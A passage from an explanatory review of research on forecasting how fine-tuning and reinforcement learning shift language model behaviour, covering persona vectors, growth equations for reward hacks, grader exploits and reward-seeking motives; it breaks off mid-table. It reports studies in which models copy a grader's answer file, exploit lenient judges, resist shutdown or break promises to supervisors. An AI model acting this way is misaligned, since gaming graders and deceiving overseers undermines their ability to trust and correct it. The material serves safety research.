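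The formula requires the behaviour's rate in the trained subject, which nobody can measure until after fine-tuning. A developer who expects training to succeed could assume a rate, say 95%, and read the forecast off the line. But the line comes from earlier runs on the same two subjects, so the forecast is an interpolation, much like predicting a contest between two text features from their other contests.

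### Forecasts from internal activity

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty. Runjin Chen and others introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Starting from a description of the trait, researchers prompt the model to show it in some answers and to avoid it in others.
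2. They average the model's activity over each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a vector for each layer.
3. They keep the vector from the layer where adding it to the model's activity changes behaviour most.

To forecast a dataset's effect, Chen's team measured how much further its answers lie along the persona vector than the model's own answers would. A dataset whose answers lie far in the dishonest direction should make the model more dishonest. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. Making the forecast requires running the model on the data but not training it.

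Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, compared persona vectors with rival methods. They trained four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one value at a time, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. They tried to predict those changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost no help in predicting the changes, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. The best methods based on the model's activity reached 0.45, which still leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Their predictions were also symmetric, so they predicted the same effect on kindness from training on honesty as on honesty from training on kindness. Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect symmetric method would reach 0.89, so this restriction accounts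 for little of the shortfall.

Li and colleagues used a simpler measure, which fits the linear example above. If the update acts mainly on features that prompts share, the behaviour should spread most to prompts that the model already represents similarly to the training prompts. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts produced more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

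That figure overstates how well the method forecasts, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For each individual question, Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activity to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. However, they trained their predictor on the same fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so their method also required a finished run. Both studies also start from datasets already known to cause misalignment, so they provide better evidence about where the harm will appear than about whether a new dataset will cause any.

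Wang and colleagues' method, which adds a summary of the training data to the activity of a model that has not been fine-tuned, does address new datasets. For one 14-billion-parameter model, it took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. It predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For one dataset, it predicted that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would name the panda as its favourite animal 23.2% of the time, but the fine-tuned model did so 63.4% of the time.

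Scoring the data can miss some of its effects, because an example's visible content isn't all that matters. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picked up from fine-tuning on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting certain small sets of prompts did not remove these traits, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and much more in another, so scoring each example separately can miss their combined effect.

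### Training a model to forecast itself

The obvious way to predict the spread without much compute is to put some of the training examples in the original model's prompt and see how it answers other questions. This often fails for emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice may tell a user to put everything into the stock market, while the original model, shown the same career advice in its prompt, refuses to give unethical advice. The accuracy of the method also depends on the starting model. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues on 24 traits, eight examples in the prompt predicted the shifts in other traits fairly well for a base model (one that has only been pretrained), with a rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was 0.16 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

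A project in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to close this gap by training the model to make the forecast. The researchers wrote slightly harmful advice in 100 domains, such as careers, education and finance, and set aside half of the domains for testing. With the other 50, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each domain and recorded how it answered questions from all 50, which gave 2,500 pairs of a training domain and a question domain.
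2. They showed the original model a few examples from the training domain, followed by a question from the other domain.
3. They trained it to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy had given.

If this works, the model can read a sample of a new dataset and answer as it would after training on it. The researchers tested the model on pairs in which at least one domain was new, and compared the harmfulness of its predicted answers with that of the actual answers after training.

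The method worked for a model with 4 billion parameters. Its forecasts had a smaller error than the untrained model's. They also beat two demanding baselines that used real results from fine-tuned copies, one ignoring the training domain and the other ignoring the question domain. The method failed for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but there the baseline that ignored the training domain was nearly perfect. This means the choice of training domain hardly affected the small model, so a forecaster had little to learn. The failure is therefore weak evidence that small models can't forecast themselves.

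The researchers stress that a person could have made many of the successful forecasts. Anyone who has seen emergent misalignment a few times will expect a model trained to give bad career advice to give bad financial advice too. They therefore tried a second set of domains about everyday preferences, where a 14-billion-parameter model also did well, but people could have guessed these links too. For example, a model trained to want to be an artist became more likely to say that it handles stress through creative activities. The researchers then tried to reproduce effects that people would not have expected, but could not do so in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the method can predict such effects.

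*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. A developer could avoid this problem by training a copy only to make forecasts and fine-tuning the original, but the copy would then be forecasting a model slightly different from itself.

### Surprises or familiar patterns

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting how traits spill over in fine-tuning, using three models:

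| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual shifts | Needs fine-tuning runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 | Yes |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 | Yes |
| Asking the model, in its system prompt, to show the trait | 0.58 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best set of instructions | 0.35 | No |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 | No |

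The method in the second row assumes that a model shifts in the same way whatever trait it is trained on, yet it did much better than Claude. A forecaster can therefore score well without knowing anything about the new dataset, so the other rows should be read with caution. For one of the models, the shifts common to all traits pointed back towards its base version, as if any fine-tuning undid some of its earlier training. The system prompt is the most useful method that needs no fine-tuning, but it works only if the developer can name the trait that the data will teach. Reasoning from human personality would also have led to some wrong predictions. For example, training the models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

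The team invited outsiders to forecast these results before releasing them. megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* that the best outside entry scored 0.36 if its blank answers are ignored and 0.28 if they count as forecasts of no change. The highest possible score was about 0.85. For one of the team's own entries, Claude made forecasts by assuming that a model learns the simplest feature that fits its training data, such as tone or format. That entry tied for last place at 0.19. These models may still have a simplicity bias, but telling a forecaster to expect one helped little without a measure of which features are simple.

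Ye and colleagues used an automated search to look for small datasets that change a model's behaviour in surprising ways. They found 6,575, with effects that are often hard to guess from reading the data. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions unrelated to distress responds to criticism with repeated apologies. To test whether people could predict such effects, they asked machine-learning researchers to read samples from 64 of the datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%.

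Both scores look less impressive given that about 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 usually gave it when it did not name the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause. Counting only the designed behaviour as correct is a better test of insight. By that measure, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can foresee effects that most experts miss, although larger models were not reliably better at it.

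The forecasters in that test chose from a list. Ye and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and suggest four side effects without a list. For 19% of the datasets, none of its suggestions matched the designed behaviour. That is a low failure rate for an open-ended question, but the other 81% include loose matches, and many of the datasets are not very surprising. The datasets are also synthetic, with about 150 examples each. A developer's real data are far larger and may have side effects that are rarer or harder to describe. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) sets a broader test, with questions about 150 fine-tuning runs, all fixed before any forecaster was evaluated.

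When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data again, some of the effects they had collected did not reappear, so here too we can only predict how likely an effect is.

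## Reinforcement learning: how an exploit's starting frequency predicts its growth

Fine-tuning on written examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a behaviour never appears among the attempts, training cannot reinforce it. A forecaster can therefore start by measuring the behaviour's base rate, which is how often the model shows it before reinforcement learning.

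The main behaviours to forecast are reward hacks, which earn a high score through a flaw in the scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain ID numbers in a large log file. The honest method takes about eight steps, but o3 listed the folder's contents, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V3 exploited such flaws 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both came from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. That training also differed from V3's in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

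### Comparing attempts within a group

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, describe one update of a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
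4. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that when a grader gives only 0 or 1, a successful answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of answers that succeed. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If one answer in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.6, but if seven succeed, each gets only 0.4. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

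### Steady growth in log-odds

Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection. In the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, a behaviour's share grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its score exceeds the average. If a behaviour has share p and always scores s more than the alternatives, then

change in p per step = s × p × (1 − p)

The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore rise by s at every step. With s = 0.23, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 50% after ln(99)/0.23 = 20 steps, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 30. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate adds only ten steps, so a low starting rate gives little protection against an exploit.

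Rad and colleagues' own equation for GRPO predicts that rare behaviours grow more slowly. With an error-free grader, a behaviour's log-odds rise in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so they rise a fifth as fast when p is 1% as when it is 50%. At 1%, the behaviour appears in one-fiftieth as many answers, and the tenfold larger advantage each of those answers receives only partly makes up for that. Under either equation, a behaviour with a base rate of exactly zero never grows.

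### A hidden reward for one word

The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) can be used to test both equations. The company had Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight language model, write stories about an ancient forest. Stories containing a particular word earned a reward, but the prompt never mentioned the word. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

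In the table below, the steady-growth column uses a rate of 0.23 throughout. The last column uses Rad and colleagues' equation, with its speed set to match the run for "forgotten".

| Hidden word | Base rate | Actual steps to 50% | Predicted, steady growth | Predicted, slower when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 |
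| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 28 | 88 |

Steady growth fits "forgotten" and "midnight" with a single rate, but it badly underestimates the time for the three rarest words. The other equation is closer for those three, though it overestimates the time for two of them and underestimates it for "Tuesday".

Errors in the base rates don't explain why the assumption of steady growth fails. For the rarest words, the published rates match counts of one, two and three stories out of 640, so they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for "Tuesday" runs from about 0.004% to 0.87%. But even from 0.004%, steady growth would take only about 44 steps.

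Prime Intellect's explanation is that an early search phase takes up most of the time when the base rate is low. At a base rate of about 0.8%, a batch of 128 stories contains one example on average, so at lower rates many batches contain none. However, the wait for the first example should be short, about three batches for "copper" and five or six for "Tuesday". Most of the delay must come afterwards, while examples are still too scarce for the model to learn quickly.

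Besides their base rates, the words differ in how well they fit into a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, as in "copper key", but "Tuesday" does not. As the model learned to use "Tuesday", its stories changed, and the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may reflect how much else had to change. Prime Intellect also gives only one time per word, so we can't tell how much the times would vary between runs.

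The company has an interest in presenting small, cheap runs as informative, because it offers hosted training and used the same post to launch a programme of free credits for reward-hacking experiments. The basic result is still plausible, but the exploit, a single word in a story, is much simpler than tampering with a test. Deng and colleagues also found that hacking doesn't always take off earlier when its starting rate is higher, because the rest of the training recipe matters too.

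### How often the grader accepts the exploit

In Prime Intellect's runs, every story with the hidden word earned the reward, but real graders accept some exploits more often than others. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies language models that judge mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". The paper defines a pattern's exposure as how often the initial policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If 2% of answers contain only "{" and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 1.2%, or about three rewarded answers in a training step of 256.

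They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 such patterns at different rates, then trained it against seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in six runs, and the base rate alone in two. In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training and were right in nine.

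This is stronger evidence than Prime Intellect's, because the forecasts were made in advance and could easily have been wrong. But it comes from one small model and a list of known patterns. The result also depended on fine-tuning. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of the patterns, and runs without the fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as if the model needed a fairly fixed number of rewarded examples. Prime Intellect's three rarest words fit this pattern. At their base rates, the model would have written about 26 stories with "ocean", 18 with "copper" and 20 with "Tuesday" in the time each word took to reach about half.

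One reason could be that a group is too small to reflect how rare a very rare behaviour is. Rad and colleagues' equation gives a success an advantage of 25 when the behaviour's share is 0.16%. But the only success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.6, however rare the behaviour is. Halving the share then halves the total push from training, so growth takes about twice as long.

This greatly changes forecasts. For a word with a base rate of 0.01%, growth would take about 40 steps if it were steady from the start, but around 1,600 if the model first needed about 20 examples at the starting rate.

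Exposure predicts only which exploit becomes common first. In several runs, another pattern later replaced the first exploit because the judge accepted the new pattern more often. Once most answers contain the first exploit, the average score is high, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still grow.

### Competition from the task

Prime Intellect's other experiments combined the hidden reward with an ordinary task. The prompt asked for a short text that met conditions such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The word "silver" earned a hidden bonus:

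reward = (1 − h) × task score + h × bonus

Here h is the weight of the hidden reward, and the bonus is 1 if the text contains "silver" and 0 otherwise. The company varied how it calculated the task score but kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same.

| Calculation of the task score | Task score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Text must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
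| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model could not improve its task score, either because the task was too hard or the score was already perfect. One reason to expect this is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose h is 0.1 and one text in a group of eight contains "silver". If all eight have the same task score, that text gets an advantage of 2.6, however small h is. If the task scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.5 to the text's advantage.

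The same effect can undermine an attempted fix. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". The rule made the hack spread more readily, because many ordinary words also contain a "v" and the task score soon stopped improving.

Lyu and colleagues also found more exploitation on hard tasks. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems used, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Easy tasks gave complete protection, unlike in Prime Intellect's runs, probably because "silver" adds a bonus to a text that already scores perfectly, whereas "{" replaces a correct answer. On easy problems, the judges already accepted more than 60% of the answers, so an exploit had to beat that rate to increase the reward. Forecasting a hack therefore requires knowing whether the model can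 earn the extra reward while still doing the task honestly.

Instructions against a hack can also speed it up. With no extra instruction, "silver" took off at step 64. It took off at step 41 when Prime Intellect told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when the model was told that it could optimize for any scoring pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the ban again sped up the hack, from step 66 to step 53, but when the model was told it could optimize for any scoring pattern, the hack did not take off within 100 steps.

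Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. If so, the ban raised the base rate of "silver". A forecaster could check this before training by sampling from the model with each instruction.

### Which cue triggers the behaviour

A base rate measures how often a model does something, but it doesn't identify which feature of the prompt will come to trigger that behavior. To study this, Cruz and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the extractability results from supervised fine-tuning also held in reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a separate model scored how positive the text was. In one task, GPT-2 earned a high reward for writing positive text after a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text otherwise. The word "review" came before every high rating and no low ones, so GPT-2 could earn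 the reward by relying on either the word or the rating.

Across several such tasks, the model was more likely to use the intended cue if that cue was easy to extract before training. The easiest to extract needed no counterexamples, meaning prompts that contain the shortcut without the intended cue. In the ratings task, the model did well on counterexamples only once they made up 5% of the prompts. When the intended cue was the amount of whitespace, they had to make up 50%. At that point GPT-2 apparently learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, so it had stopped using the shortcut without learning the intended cue.

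The result suggests that measurements of extractability carry over to reinforcement learning, at least in the direction of their effect. But GPT-2 was a small model even at the time, each task had only two cues, and the researchers excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on ordinary prompts.

### Growth without a useful reward

Both growth equations assume that a behaviour spreads because it scores better than the alternatives. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a behaviour can sometimes spread without this advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random, with even odds. Its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

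Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even though they earned no more reward than other answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%, so the limit holds back rare choices more than common ones. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer consistently increased the use of code or accuracy. A behaviour that is already common can therefore become more common even when the reward neither favours nor penalises it.

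The effect depends heavily on the model. Random rewards usually failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. The instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code, while one version of OLMo 2 wrote it in 98% of its answers but was less accurate when it did. Someone who knew only the reward could not have predicted these differences.

Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions that leaked into the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this view. On a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, random and other flawed rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. If memorization explains the gains, that would weaken the claim about reasoning,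 but not the evidence that training amplified the use of code.

Model families also differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned coding exploits very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for them. EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on one set of exploits and tested them on another. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them, so this test alone would not have shown a difference between the two. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

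### Exploits too rare to sample

A forecaster who samples n answers and finds no exploit can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million answers. Whether training can amplify an exploit that rare depends on the length of the run, although Prime Intellect claims that no hack is too rare. A one-in-a-million behaviour would probably never appear in one of Prime Intellect's 100-step runs, which produce about 12,800 texts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with over 100 million attempts, enough for the behaviour to appear about 100 times even if training did not make it more common.

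EleutherAI used importance sampling to try to estimate such rates without taking millions of samples. They gave a model the opening words of reasoning that leads towards an exploit and counted how often an exploit followed. They then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening on its own. If an opening leads to an exploit 10% of the time, but the model would write it only once in 100,000 attempts, that opening adds about one in a million to the estimated rate.

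To get realistic openings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached, then let it write its own reasoning. They tested the method at several points while training GPT-OSS 20B on other exploits. For comparison, they measured the true rate by sampling up to 64 answers per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
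| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low, so a developer who relied on it would have felt too safe. By checkpoint 76, the estimate was 140%, which is impossible. It became reasonably accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

The early estimates were too low because the method started from reasoning about how to cheat, and 62.5% of the successful exploits at checkpoint 15 contained no such reasoning. The model had mostly produced them by accident. Explicit reasoning about exploits became common only later. That behavior is closer to reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by reasoning about what the grader will reward.

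The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Ranking the cases by their trend over just the first few checkpoints put all six in which an exploit later became common above all ten in which it did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI had not trained on exploits, so the test was easy. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve. Nobody yet knows whether the trend would distinguish exploits that grow from those that don't within a single reinforcement learning run.

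## Reward-seeking: selection models and measurements on frontier training runs

A coding model can pass its tests because it is trying to solve the user's problem or because it is trying to score well with the grader. If both motives produce the same code, they earn the same reward, so reward-seeking can fit the training signal as well as the intended motive does. A conflict test for these motives needs a situation where solving the user's problem and scoring well require different behavior.

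Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples in which a model does one, both or neither:

| | Reasons about what will score well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploits a flaw in the scoring** | Expects hard-coded test results to score higher, so writes them | A simple game-playing agent steers a boat in circles because this earns points |
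| **Does the task as intended** | Expects the grader to catch hard-coded results, so solves the problem | Solves the problem without thinking about the score |

If a model avoids cheating only because it predicts it will be caught, it behaves well under a competent grader. Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool.

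### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Biologists describe such side effects with the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then

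change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is the average of ω × s minus the average of ω times the average of s. It is positive when answers that show more of the trait become more probable.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that each come with a hint from the user, and the grader rewards only correct answers. The trait is following the hint.

| | Correct | Wrong |
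|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | 30% | 10% |
| Ignores the hint | 20% | 40% |

If one step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.9, the share that follows the hint rises from 40% to 0.30 × 1.1 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 42%, although the grader never rewarded following hints. The covariance is 0.42 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.02. If the hint-following answers had been half correct and half wrong, like the rest, the share would have stayed at 40%.

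Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions of this kind. When the hints in training were right at least 50% of the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time (chance for four options) or 10% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

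They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve word problems. The estimated changes between training steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. (For internal features the equation has a second term, because the same answer can activate a feature differently after an update. The researchers removed this term by freezing the layers up to the one they measured.)

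The equation can only account for a change after it has happened, because finding ω requires the model from after the training step. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and note that predicting a whole run would require further assumptions about how ω evolves. Their closest result to a forecast is that features positively correlated with reward before training generally rose, and negatively correlated features generally fell. The initial correlation indicated the direction of the change but not its size, and the features levelled off after three to five steps while accuracy was still improving.

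Reflection AI made numerical forecasts from the model before reinforcement learning. In its equation, the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts. For a pass-or-fail reward, this makes progress about 3.6 times as fast when half the attempts pass as when 2% do. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains for the separate components of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. These forecasts cover only what the grader scores directly, which excludes any motive that leaves no trace in the answer.

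### When two motives earn the same reward

Suppose a model fails in 90% of attempts, succeeds out of a wish to help in 6%, and succeeds out of a wish to please the grader in 4%. Rewarding success makes both motives more common. Under the replicator equation, equally rewarded behaviours grow by the same factor, so the wish to help would still account for 60% of the successes at the end of training.

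The research group Geodesic analysed a toy model that gives a different answer. Each option has its own parameter, which changes in proportion to the option's advantage and to how often the model already chooses it. The more common of two equally good options therefore grows faster. In the example above, the wish to help would account for 82% of the successes when the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and for 92% when it succeeds in 99%. If the wish to please the grader had started at 6% instead, it would have been the one to grow faster.

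Chance can also decide which option wins. When Geodesic simulated training on small batches from an exactly even start, the option that came up more often in the first few steps tended to dominate, so here too a forecaster could give only probabilities.

Geodesic then made the two motives lead to different behavior outside training. It simulated three runs that started with different mixtures of the motives. Success rates in training were identical, so a developer watching the reward could not have told the runs apart, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive kept behaving well in new conditions.

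A favourable start gives less protection against cheating when cheating earns more reward than honest work. In another simulation, the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, so honest attempts earned an average reward of 0.8, while a hack always earned 1. If the hack was rare at first, the model learned to work honestly, then switched to the hack after enough further training.

Geodesic present these models as illustrations, not as proof that language models behave this way. The gap between 60% and 92% in the example shows how much the result depends on the assumed equation. A real network also shares parameters between motives, so strengthening one motive could strengthen another.

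### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking may also have an advantage that most motives lack. Asking what the grader wants can help with almost any task, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL*, a post that sets out a toy model of this idea, divides a model's attempts into those that reason about the grader and those that don't. Three quantities determine which kind wins:

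- The skill gap is the difference in success rate between the two kinds of attempt.
- Learnability is how quickly each kind improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much a change learned in one training environment carries over to the others.

A simplified calculation shows how they interact. Suppose attempts with reward-seeking succeed 90% of the time and other attempts 50%, a gap of 0.4. Each step raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by a tenth of the current gap, and the gap shrinks by 2% per step as the model learns to do the task without thinking about the grader. The total rise in log-odds is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.02 = 2. If reward-seeking starts at 1%, it levels off at about 7%.

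Suppose training includes more environments, and each passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other, but task skill does not transfer. With 14 environments the total rise is 4.6, enough to take reward-seeking from 1% to 50%, and with 30 environments it reaches 96%. If task skill transferred equally well, the gap would close faster by the same factor and the extra environments would make no difference. In the post's own simulations of dissimilar environments, more variety favoured reward-seeking if reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skill.

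The number of environments needed depends on the growth equation. In the simplified version, each tenfold drop in the starting rate requires 12 more environments. In the post's model, each tenfold drop instead multiplies the number required by a roughly constant factor. The model predicts the direction of the effect, but developers can't yet use it to calculate how much variety is safe.

The post lists several unrealistic assumptions in its model. For example, the model assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't improve attempts that reason about the grader. If it did, reward-seeking would be more likely to win, since a reward-seeker also has to write working code. One commenter objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. Reward-seeking may not be worth learning if it only adds a step to what the network can already do in each environment. Another commenter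 suggested that context-specific motives might make the best strategies in each context easier to find.

A broader objection is that varied training could favour other motives too. One commenter noted that arithmetic also generalizes across tasks, so generalizing doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Even if varied training favours general motives, the toy model doesn't predict which one a network will acquire.

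Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research formalize this approach as Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training procedures. They aim to compare and test claims about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. Testing the claim about environment variety would require holding total compute fixed, because adding environments often means training for longer, which could itself increase reward-seeking.

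Measuring these pressures does not yet let developers choose a model's motives. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, finds *Physics of RL* useful for distinguishing changes in what a model does from changes in why it does it, but urges humility about predicting how interventions will affect motives.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a conflict test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. Changing a reward-seeking model's beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour.

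The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and another authority wanted. They did this because stating the grader's preference in a prompt might make the model suspect a test. For example, one copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If both copies followed the grader, they would write different code.

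The documents had to describe two authorities because a model that learns only about the grader's preference may infer that users share it. In early tests with one authority, that inference made the results useless. The final measure is the difference between the two copies' log-odds of using double quotation marks, and it is positive if they follow the grader's preference.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which authority a version had been trained to please. However, on three of four tests the version trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

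For o3, the researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each saved version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions were more likely to follow the grader over each of the other authorities. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at acting on the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

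The researchers then tested a preference with moral weight. They taught some copies of the model that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught others the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
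|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
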